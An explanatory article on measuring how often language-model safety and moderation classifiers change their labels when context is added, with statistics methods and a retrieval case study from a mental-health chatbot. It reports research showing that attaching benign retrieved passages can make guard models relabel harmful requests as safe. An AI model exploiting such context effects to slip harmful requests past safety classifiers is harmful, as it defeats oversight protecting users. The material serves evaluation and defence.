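# How stable a language model's labels are when its context changes

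## What does it mean for a classifier to be consistent with itself?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into fixed categories. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used as classifiers to label posts, chat messages and other models' replies as safe or unsafe, harmful or harmless, at risk or not at risk. A classifier is consistent with itself when it gives the same item the same label each time. Language models are not always consistent, partly because the text they label usually comes with other text, which can change the label.

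Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's house without leaving a trace. A second model, which screens requests before the chatbot answers them, labels the question "unsafe". The chatbot's software then looks up an encyclopaedia paragraph on the history of door locks and puts it in front of the question. The screening model labels the two together "safe", although the person still wants the same thing and the paragraph contains nothing about the person or the house.

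This exchange is invented, but *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on thousands of harmful requests, first alone and then with passages from Wikipedia. In our example, the question about the house is the *item*, the text that needs a label. The paragraph about locks is *added context*, which is any text the model receives along with the item. Looking the paragraph up and placing it in the input is *retrieval*. The screening model is a *guard model*, which labels requests to another model, or that model's replies, as safe or unsafe.

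### How a prompted model produces a label

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A developer can use the model as a classifier by arranging the text so that the next token is the label. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for Llama Guard, a family of guard models. The prompt contains a list of unsafe categories, such as violent crimes and defamation, and a conversation, and it ends with an instruction to assess only the last message. The first line of the model's answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the message violates.

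The answer is a word, but there is a number behind it. In Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of these models, the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a safety classifier with three billion parameters, gives the arithmetic in full. Each input has an instruction that sets the task and its strictness, a yes/no query such as "Does this content promote violence?", and a document, which is the item. The model computes a raw score for the token "yes" and another for the token "no", and the safety score is

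s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If s is above 0.5, the label is "yes".

Suppose a message on its own gets raw scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". Then s is 0.73, and the model labels the message as violent. With a paragraph of added context, the raw scores become 1.2 and 1.5, so s falls to 0.43 and the label changes to "no". Since s depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, the paragraph changed the label by shifting that gap by 1.3. The same shift would lower s from 0.95 to 0.84 for another message and leave its label unchanged. Whether a label changes therefore depends on both how far the context shifts the gap and how close the message was to the threshold.

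The model processes the whole input in one computation, which produces one pair of scores. Tags and instructions mark where the item starts, but they are also text in that input and don't isolate the item from the rest of it.

Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion along with the reasoning behind it. UC San Diego, which offers one of these models to its users, gives a short example in its documentation. The policy forbids requests for credentials or secret keys, and the item to classify is "Send me the production API key." The model returns a 1 for a violation or a 0 for none, with the name of the category. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reasoning appears in a separate part of the output so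 that staff can audit how the model reached its decision. Because the label depends partly on this reasoning, a stray paragraph in the context can change the label either directly or by changing the reasoning.

Classifiers trained for a single task work differently. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and train a model on them. The classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the developers must retrain the classifier, whereas the operator of a prompted model only has to edit the prompt. Trained classifiers are still used, though. They are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning models.

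A classifier's consistency across contexts depends more on its input than on how it was built. A spam filter that receives only a single message cannot change its label because of a retrieved document. But a trained classifier may also take in a good deal of surrounding text, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) does. The earlier version of this guard model wrote its label as text. The new version instead has a small trained layer that converts the model's internal state, at each token of a reply, into a probability of "unsafe", so it can screen the reply while the chatbot is still producing it. It still takes in a policy preamble, the user's prompt and the reply so far, and any of these could change the probability.

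### Where these classifiers work in 2026

The largest public example is social media. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that a system will take over only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods in all of the company's tests.

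Meta already uses language models to moderate content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, credits them with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity and sexual content on Facebook. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI has replaced human reviewers for half of all review requests so far and is expected to do so for nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) notes that the company is also starting to use AI to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. AI labels may therefore affect both which posts Meta removes and the statistics outsiders use to judge its moderation.

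Guard models do similar work inside AI products. In October 2025 OpenAI described Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks the output of its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. For biology and self-harm, the company uses two stages. Small, fast classifiers pick out content in those domains, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed taxonomy. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

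Chatbot companies also run classifiers that look for users in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and the notification goes out only if they share the concern. In Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a banner with helpline numbers appears when a conversation touches on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude itself. Anthropic elsewhere describes this classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations, and it flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real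 ones. The banner appears without human review, which is reasonable because an unnecessary banner does little harm.

Two further uses are less visible to the public. In safety evaluations, developers ask a *judge model*, a general language model with grading instructions, to rate how another model behaved. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examines one such evaluation, VERA-MH, in which a judge model rates how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be at risk of suicide. Developers also use language models to clean training data. For *Shieldstral*'s training set, developers had an open-source model relabel examples from public safety datasets, then removed those where the new label differed from the original. In this case, a label that changed for no good reason would remove an example from the next classifier's training data, and nobody would be notified.

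### What surrounds the item

In all of these settings the item is only part of the input, and sometimes a small part. The input nearly always includes a policy too, which may be a list of categories, a paragraph of definitions or, in Shieldstral's case, an instruction to flag borderline content. A different policy should often produce a different label, since a post about cheating at video games breaks the rules of some forums and not of others. Testing for consistency therefore means holding the policy fixed and varying the rest.

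Conversation history is probably the most common addition. Llama Guard classifies the last message, but its template also includes the messages before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes extending the history across separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, or "safety summaries", about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them when a serious concern arises later. One model's assessment can therefore become part of the context for a later one, and if the first is wrong, the second starts with wrong information.

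Details about the user also matter. To detect impersonation, Meta uses profile details and posting patterns as well as the name. In one of its tests, a new login location, a changed password and profile edits together pointed to a stolen account, although each looked harmless alone. Retrieved documents, by contrast, are selected by software for their resemblance to the item, usually to help a chatbot write a better answer. They may be about the same topic and still contain no information about what this user intends.

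### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several different comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Most people who ask whether a classifier works want to know whether its labels agree with the truth. For safety questions, the right label usually comes from people. The VERA-MH study, for example, takes the consensus of clinicians as its main reference. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, use the term "validity" for agreement with the truth. They compare models' labels for financial news with two quite different standards of truth, the labels of a commercial news service and what the market actually did.

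Two models agree when they give the same item the same label. Megahed and colleagues call this inter-rater reliability, a term from psychology, where the raters are human. The VERA-MH study compares four judge models in this way. Agreement is encouraging but not decisive, since two models with similar training may make the same mistake. Disagreement affects people who post online, because one company's system may accept a post that another's rejects.

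Agreement between repeated runs measures how often one model gives the same label to the same input. Language models normally draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an item near the threshold may be labeled "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next. Megahed and colleagues measure this agreement as intra-rater reliability, running every model five times on each article. Developers can make a model always take the most probable token by setting its "temperature" to zero, but Megahed and colleagues note that researchers have reached conflicting findings on whether this makes the output fully repeatable. The *noise floor* is how often the label differs between identical runs.

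A classifier's *intra-model consistency* is the share of items that keep their label when only the added context changes and the model, policy and item stay the same. Good agreement between repeated runs does not guarantee it. A perfectly repeatable model returns the same label whenever it receives the same input, but an item with a retrieved paragraph and the same item without one are two different inputs, and the model can label them differently every time. The noise floor still matters, because some of the labels that differ between two contexts would also have differed between repeated runs with the same context.

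Published papers use similar terms for different kinds of consistency. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) uses "intra-model consistency" in the sense given above, for labels with and without retrieval. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same phrase for consistency across three repeated runs of a model that estimates anxiety and depression scores from speech transcripts. The two papers' consistency figures are therefore not directly comparable.

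Intra-model consistency is also separate from correctness. During the development of *HaloGuard 2.0*, one configuration of the trained layer made the model give the same prediction for every input. Such a classifier is useless, yet it has perfect intra-model consistency because added context can never change its label. OpenAI, on the other hand, points out that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A model that changes its label after seeing those signs is responding to relevant information. She et al. therefore require an unchanged label only where the retrieved text doesn't affect whether the request or reply is safe.

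## How is a change of label measured?

To measure whether added context changes a language model's labels, a researcher can have the model label the same items with and without the context and count the labels that differ. Statisticians call this a paired design. The count alone doesn't show how many of the changes the context caused, because labels can also differ between two identical runs.

### Labelling every item twice

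The researcher first chooses the items and the context for each one. The model labels every item alone and then again with its context. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, policy, prompt wording, temperature and threshold. The researcher then compares the two labels for each item.

She and colleagues used this design with 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections, and combined each request with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched it. For guard models that check replies, they also had to keep the reply the same. A chatbot that receives five passages writes a different reply from one that receives none, so a changed label could reflect a changed reply. They therefore generated each reply once, with the passages, and showed it to the guard model twice, once with the plain request and once with the expanded one.

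Comparing the labels each item gets in different contexts reveals changes that averages can miss. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, point out that a model can be equally accurate under two equivalent instructions but get different items right under each.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap is better evidence that the second candidate is stronger if both took the same exam. On a well-known set of 164 programming problems, two typical models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing, and by about 8 if it takes the pairing into account.

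### Lost and gained labels

The *flip rate* is the number of flips divided by the number of items. If 100 of 1,000 posts get a different label when context is added, the flip rate is 10% and intra-model consistency is 90%. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so a company can measure it on any day's posts.

A change of label is measured against the label the same model gives without the context. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests judge models on noisy text, explains why one judge's labels should not serve as the reference for all. When the judges called a text biased, two of them leaned towards opposite sides even on clean text. With a shared reference, those differences would have counted as changes of label.

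A flip rate cannot separate improvement from damage, however, unless the correct labels are known. A *negative flip* turns a correct label into a wrong one, and a *positive flip* turns a wrong label into a correct one. She and colleagues could separate the two for requests, because every request in their set was harmful. They had no correct labels for the replies, so they examined 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guard model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make the same distinction for chatbots under pushback from users, where a single flip rate combines corrections with capitulations.

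When the correct labels are known, each item belongs in one of four cells. The numbers here are made up for an example of 1,000 posts with two possible labels.

| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without context** | Both right: 820 | Lost: 60 |
| **Wrong without context** | Gained: 40 | Both wrong: 80 |

Accuracy falls from 88% to 86%, and the flip rate is 10%. To judge whether the fall could be chance, a researcher can use a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the *discordant* items, those in the "lost" and "gained" cells, because the other 900 have no effect on the difference in accuracy. If the context made no difference to accuracy, each discordant item would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

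(b − c)² / (b + c),

which is 20² / 100 = 4.0 in this case. When accuracy has not really changed, a value this large turns up about 4.6% of the time.

That figure is an approximation. The exact version calculates the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. This is 5.7%, so the two versions fall on opposite sides of the customary 5% threshold. The exact version matters most when there are few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares ways of detecting AI-written text with and without context, switches to it when there are fewer than 25 discordant items.

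McNemar's test compares accuracy, so a researcher studying label stability can easily misread it. If 50 of 1,000 labels changed from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero, although the flip rate would be 10%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found a similar case when they tested compressed versions of a small Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions. One version flipped 8.7% of the scores, but its accuracy stayed within 0.05 percentage points of the original's. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far too large a drop to be chance. The researchers conclude that the balance of losses and gains is a better guide than the flip rate. That is good advice for an engineer checking whether a cheaper model is as accurate as the original. It is less useful to someone whose post a moderation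 system has wrongly removed, because a correct decision about another person's post does not make up for the error.

Another limitation of the four cells is that they can miss a change of label when there are more than two labels. Suppose a message describes a panic attack, and the model labels it "trauma" without context and "no risk" with context. Both labels are wrong, so the message goes into the "both wrong" cell, although the label changed and the user may now get no help. The study *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* applies the four-cell table to seven categories, so its discordant counts omit any change from one wrong label to another. With three or more labels, the discordant share is only a lower limit on the flip rate. Adding the share of items in the "both wrong" cell gives the upper limit.

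*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports two models that each changed about 19.5% of their answers after the same kind of change to the prompt. One lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The paper attributes the smaller loss to that model more often swapping one wrong answer for another, but the totals would also fit if it had made more positive flips, from a wrong answer to a right one. A full table of labels, with one row for each label without context and one column for each label with it, would show which explanation is correct. Every entry off the table's diagonal counts flips.

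### Labels that change on their own

Suppose a model labels a message "unsafe" with probability 0.9 each time it runs, and "safe" otherwise. The first of two runs gives "unsafe" and the second "safe" 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, and the reverse happens another 9% of the time. So two runs on the same input disagree 18% of the time. If one of the runs included an extra paragraph of context that had no effect, the labels would still differ 18% of the time.

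For a probability p, the rate is 2p(1 − p). It peaks at 50% when p is 0.5 and falls to about 2% when p is 0.99. The *noise floor* of a set of items is the average of this rate across them.

Setting the temperature to zero should bring the noise floor to zero, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

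The company's engineers asked one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

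A classifier that writes out its reasoning before answering is probably more prone to diverge in this way than one that answers with a single token, because its output can diverge at any of hundreds of tokens instead of just one.

Rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two options are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how differences in the last digit can then change the chosen token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that the variation between runs was negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore mostly affects items near the threshold. Context also flips these items most easily, so the two causes are hard to separate without measuring the noise alone.

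The most direct way to measure a change of label is to run the same command again. When Kübler and colleagues did this at temperature zero, 1.3% of the scores changed. Between 2.4% and 2.8% changed when they varied only the software, the number of chips or the type of chip, none of which should affect the answers in theory.

In a larger set of repeated runs, Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative for the company's share price, five times each at temperature zero, for a total of 94,500 labels. According to their summary, the models gave the same label all five times on 90 to 98% of articles. The results for individual models vary more because they count an invalid answer, such as "neutral", as a disagreement. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most consistent at 98.4%, while GPT-4o reached 92.3% and the smallest DeepSeek model 76.2%.

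These percentages cannot simply be subtracted from 100 to give a noise floor, because five runs have more chances to disagree than two. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses a formula, originally for different wordings of a prompt, that gives the chance that two answers picked at random from a larger number agree. If V runs produce each label c a total of n_c times, that chance is

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1)).

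An article with four "positive" labels and one "negative" lacks perfect agreement, but its P is 12/20, or 60%. The average P over all articles can be calculated from the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which Megahed and colleagues report for each model. With two possible labels, the coefficient is (P − 0.5) / 0.5. The smallest DeepSeek model has a coefficient of 0.85, so its average P is about 92.5%. Two of its valid labels for the same article therefore differed about 7.5% of the time, far less than the 24% of articles without perfect agreement. Two labels differed about 3.5% of the time for GPT-4o and about 0.5% for Gemma 3 27B.

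The noise floor also depends on the task. In *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026), a model labelled software projects in three identical passes. The three labels matched for 94.75% of projects on a yes/no question, but for only 88.05% when the model chose among several styles of software architecture.

A noise floor can change a study's conclusion. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions, repeating each question once with the options in a different order and once with them in the same order.

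| Model | Answers that changed, same order | Answers that changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.7% of its answers when the order changed, but it changed nearly as many when the prompt was repeated in the same order, so the 6.7% can't all be attributed to reordering. GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which the difference between the two rates was too large to put down to chance. Both columns compare two answers at a time. When Ok and colleagues instead counted every question whose answer changed anywhere across four orders, GPT-6 Luna's rate rose to 34.2%, mostly because four answers have more chances to differ than two.

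Repeating only the condition without context can still mislead. Suppose a model labels a message "unsafe" with probability 0.5 without context and 0.9 with a paragraph of context. Two runs without the paragraph disagree 50% of the time, and so do one run without it and one with it. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives zero, even though the paragraph made the label much more consistent. The effect appears only when the condition with the paragraph is also repeated, because two of those runs disagree just 18% of the time. For two labels and independent runs, the disagreement between the conditions exceeds the average of the two noise floors (here 50% and 18%) by the square of the change in probability. In this example, the difference is 50 − 34 = 16 percentage points, or 0.4². Researchers who run both conditions twice can make this correction for a whole set of items.

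*When Noise Fabricates Bias* compares each judge's label for the noisy text with the same judge's label from a single run on the clean text, and argues that this already removes the inconsistency judges show on clean text. The comparison does remove differences between judges, but if a judge would have given a different label on a second clean run, it still counts that change as an effect of the noisy text.

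Even a measured noise floor is an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which studies how to choose a model for each query, found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs. The paper acknowledges that one of its conclusions would have been different if this figure had been below 4.42%. It also notes that two runs are not enough to distinguish a temporary server fault from a model that is always this noisy.

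### When one label is rare

Most posts on a social network break no rules, and most chatbot users are not in danger. In such settings, the flip rate can be small even when context greatly changes which cases are flagged. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 posts without context and 20 with it, but only 10 posts are flagged both times. The flip rate is 2%, although half of the posts flagged without context are no longer flagged with it.

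| | Flagged with context | Not flagged with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged without context** | 10 | 10 |
| **Not flagged without context** | 10 | 970 |

Suppose a model labels 1,000 people in each of two contexts and flags 20 each time, but only 10 people are flagged in both. Twenty labels have changed, so the flip rate is 2% and consistency is 98%. Yet half of the original flags have disappeared, and half of the flags in the second context are new. If the flags are for suicide risk and determine who gets help, the change of context means that 10 people lose help and 10 others gain it.

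Cohen's kappa, a measure from psychology, allows for the fact that two sets of labels agree on many items by chance when one label is very common. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Here the observed agreement, P_o, is 0.98. Two classifiers that each flagged 2% of posts at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608 of them, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. By a common rule of thumb, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. Weber and colleagues used kappa to compare each model's labels before and after various prompt changes, and none of their eight models scored above 0.75 for any change.

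Some researchers criticize kappa because it depends heavily on how common each label is. If the classifier flagged 500 posts in each condition, 490 of them in both, the flip rate would again be 2%, but kappa would be 0.96. *Flip-Flop Consistency* omits a version of kappa for this reason and reports plain agreement. Megahed and colleagues recommend calculating several coefficients, which worked well for their articles, half of them positive and half negative. On the 1,000 posts above, however, the coefficients differ widely. Kappa is 0.49, Brennan–Prediger is 0.96, and Gwet's AC1, which statisticians designed to be less sensitive to rare labels, is 0.98.

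Sensitivity to rare labels is an advantage in moderation, because the flagged posts are the ones that matter. The counts are even clearer than a coefficient, because readers can understand them without knowing how the coefficient treats chance. Ten of 20 flags disappeared, and 10 of 980 unflagged posts gained a flag.

### How many items a test needs

A flip rate measured on a sample of items is only an estimate of the rate on all the items that the classifier will meet. For a flip rate f and n items, an approximate 95% interval is

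f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / n).

For a measured flip rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 percentage points either way with 200 items and about 2 with 1,000. So a test on 200 items cannot reliably distinguish a model that flips 8% of its labels from one that flips 12%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

An estimate of how often a label changes can depend on far fewer items than the sample contains. In the rare-label example, the estimate that half of the flags disappear comes from only 20 flagged posts, and its interval runs from about 28% to 72%. Another thousand ordinary posts would add only about 20 flags, so a researcher who wants to know how stable the flags are would do better to collect posts that are likely to be flagged.

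Related items also add less information than the same number of independent items. She et al. tested guard models on 54,179 replies, written by eight chatbots in response to the same 6,795 requests. A passage that changes a guard model's label for one reply may well change its labels for the other seven replies to the same request, so a confidence interval that treats all the replies as independent will be too narrow.

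Wang separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, so reducing data noise requires more questions. Megahed and colleagues planned for both, using five runs per article and a sample-size method for human raters. For the same margin of error, that method required 216 articles for AC1, 847 for plain agreement and 1,317 for Brennan–Prediger, so they chose 1,350.

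### What to report with a flip rate

Readers need to know how researchers chose the items, because the choice affects the flip rate. Kübler and colleagues removed nearly half of the questions from a large benchmark, keeping mainly those whose scores sometimes changed under mild randomness. This raised the flip rate of the same compressed model from 15.5% to 24.4%. A test set of borderline posts will likewise give a higher flip rate than a random sample of a day's posts. Both can be useful, but only the random sample shows how often users will encounter a flip.

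Researchers also need to report how they treat invalid answers. If context makes a classifier answer "unsure" more often and the researchers drop those answers, the flip rate may look low because the classifier has stopped giving usable labels. Counting invalid answers as a separate label avoids this.

A short report of the rare-label example could be adequate, as in this one with invented details. "We drew 1,000 posts at random from one week and labelled them with and without the three most similar earlier posts in the context, using one fixed version of the model, temperature zero and the same policy. The label changed for 2.0% of posts (95% interval 1.1 to 2.9%). Ten of 20 flags disappeared and ten new ones appeared. Our moderators judged six of the lost flags and three of the new ones correct. When we repeated identical runs, 0.3% of labels differed without the earlier posts and 0.4%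 with them. The model gave no invalid answers."

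## How often did retrieval change the labels in a mental-health chatbot?

Wysa is a chatbot app that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. It relies partly on a language model's labels of users' messages to notice when someone may be at risk. In July 2026 five of the company's employees published a test of how retrieval affects those labels. Across six models, retrieval changed 12% to 39% of the labels. The researchers concluded that larger models are inherently more stable, but their counts don't establish this, because one weak model changed far more labels than the rest, mostly for the better, and the order of the other five is uncertain.

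### How the test worked

For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, the researchers gathered conversations between users and the chatbot. Some were real, with identifying details removed, and others were synthetic versions of real conversations. Wysa's therapists gave each message one of seven labels: illegal activity, harm towards others, abuse towards a child, panic attack, trauma, prompt injection (an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions) or no risk.

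The abstract gives self-harm as an example of a category, but none of the seven categories covers self-harm or suicide. So we can't tell from the results how retrieval affects the labelling of suicidal messages, which is probably the first thing a reader would want to know about a mental-health chatbot.

The researchers set aside a smaller part of the labelled messages for retrieval and used the rest for testing. Each model labelled 1,680 test messages twice, first when the software could look up related material in the set-aside messages, and then with only the model's own knowledge. The researchers set the temperature to zero. They kept only conversations in which at least one message triggered retrieval, so the sample doesn't represent everything users write to Wysa.

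She and colleagues added Wikipedia passages that had no bearing on the right label. Wysa's retrieved material was far more informative because it came from a collection that the therapists had labelled. It could show a model how the therapists use the categories, for instance where they draw the line between a panic attack and trauma. A category's name leaves some room for interpretation. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that a judge model relied partly on what the names of its labels suggested. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral codes and left the definitions unchanged, the judge agreed only moderately with its earlier labels, with a kappa of 0.57 for one set of labels and 0.55 for the other. Many of the changes in Wysa's test may come from models picking up the therapists' usage.

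For some test messages, retrieval may have given the model something close to the answer. This would have happened if a real message was in the retrieval collection and its synthetic version was in the test set. The researchers reduced this risk by removing near-duplicates, but a looser rewrite could have passed the filter.

The test covered only the classifier, which in the app works alongside rule-based filters, fixed escalation procedures and human review. The researchers left these other safeguards out to isolate the effect of retrieval, so a message that a model missed in the test might still be caught in the app.

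Wysa was also studying its own product. All five authors declare that they work for the company, and its therapists supplied the correct labels. The paper gives no figure for how often two therapists agreed on a label, but it includes enough counts for outsiders to check the main conclusions.

### The published results

| Model | Labels changed | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
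|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.5% | 76.1% | 82.6% |
| o4-mini | 17.4% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.2% | 48.3% | 72.7% |

Four of the six models became significantly more accurate with retrieval, by McNemar's test. The small gain for GPT-5 mini and the small loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro could both be due to chance. The abstract of an earlier version of *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* reported five significant gains rather than four.

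Retrieval helped most in the categories that models had been missing. Without it, GPT-4.1 nano recognised 4 of the 148 messages about child abuse and labelled nearly all the others "no risk". With it, the model recognised 74 but still missed the other half. It also recognised 73.6% of panic attacks, up from 16.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 62%, up from 30%.

The models also agreed with each other more with retrieval. GPT-4.1 nano gave the same label as GPT-5 mini for 49% of messages without retrieval and 73% with it. The researchers say the models became more consistent as a group and that smaller models flagged certain cues more consistently. GPT-4.1 nano still had the lowest intra-model consistency of the six, because retrieval moved its labels away from its own earlier ones and towards those of the other models.

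### More false alarms

With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 86.1% of panic attacks instead of 56.3%, but the share of its "panic attack" labels that were correct fell from 90.7% to 63.5%. These percentages imply that, for every 100 messages about a panic attack, the model caught about 30 more and raised about 44 more false alarms.

Gemini also became worse at recognising harmless messages. It gave 9.9% of them some risk label without retrieval and 24.8% with retrieval. For o4-mini, the increase was from 9.9% to 16.4%. At least one of the Gemini figures must be wrong, though, because the published percentages without retrieval give an F1 score of 0.84, but the paper reports 0.72. The F1 score combines the share of harmless messages a model recognises with the share of its "no risk" labels that are correct.

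Retrieval gave GPT-4.1 nano a better trade-off on child abuse. The share of its "child abuse" labels that were correct rose from 66.7% to 79.6%, and the researchers conclude that false positives did not increase sharply. However, combined with the counts of recognised messages, the percentages imply that the number of wrong "child abuse" labels rose from 2 out of 6 without retrieval to 19 out of 93 with it. The 17 additional false alarms still seem well worth accepting, since the model also recognised 70 more cases.

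The researchers argue that false alarms matter less than missed cases. The app offers helplines and crisis resources when a conversation is flagged, whereas a missed one may leave a user in crisis without help. That is reasonable for a single message, but the total number of false alarms can still be large because most conversations don't involve a crisis. According to Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises*, 2.8% of a sample of 53,000 conversations centred on self-injury or suicide. If 28 of 1,000 conversations were about a crisis, a classifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-alarm rates would raise about 96 false alarms without retrieval and 241 with it. This is only an illustration, since the retrieval study had no category for suicide and labelled messages, not whole conversations.

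The layers outside the test also affect whether a better label helps anyone. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Wysa's consumer app with psychiatrists from Stanford between January and April 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rates the app's risk for teenagers "Unacceptable". Testers found that it missed combinations of warning signs for eating disorders, mania and psychosis. When the app did detect a possible crisis, the user could choose "You misunderstood", and the app accepted this without further questions. A user in real danger could therefore dismiss a correct alarm as easily as a false one. Common Sense Media didn't measure label changes or identify which layer had failed, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the retrieval study.

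### Are larger models more stable?

The researchers think that larger models change their labels only on a few borderline messages, where retrieval adds new clues, and that smaller models change more labels because they have less knowledge. Their evidence is the change rates, which range from 12% for GPT-5 mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 nano.

Those rates are lower limits, because the counts omit changes from one wrong label to another. Adding the messages that a model got wrong both times gives the upper limit. GPT-5 mini had 201 counted changes and got 248 messages wrong both times, so it changed between 201 and 449 labels, or 12% to 27%.

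The figures below are calculations from the paper's counts, not results that the researchers published.

| Model | Possible flip rate | Correct labels lost | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0–26.7% | 87 of 1,318 (6.6%) | 114 of 362 (31.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4–27.1% | 88 of 1,312 (6.7%) | 154 of 368 (41.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.5–28.4% | 76 of 1,279 (5.9%) | 184 of 401 (45.9%) |
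| o4-mini | 17.4–33.5% | 81 of 1,199 (6.8%) | 212 of 481 (44.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5–33.3% | 189 of 1,310 (14.4%) | 172 of 370 (46.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.2–59.1% | 124 of 811 (15.3%) | 535 of 869 (61.6%) |

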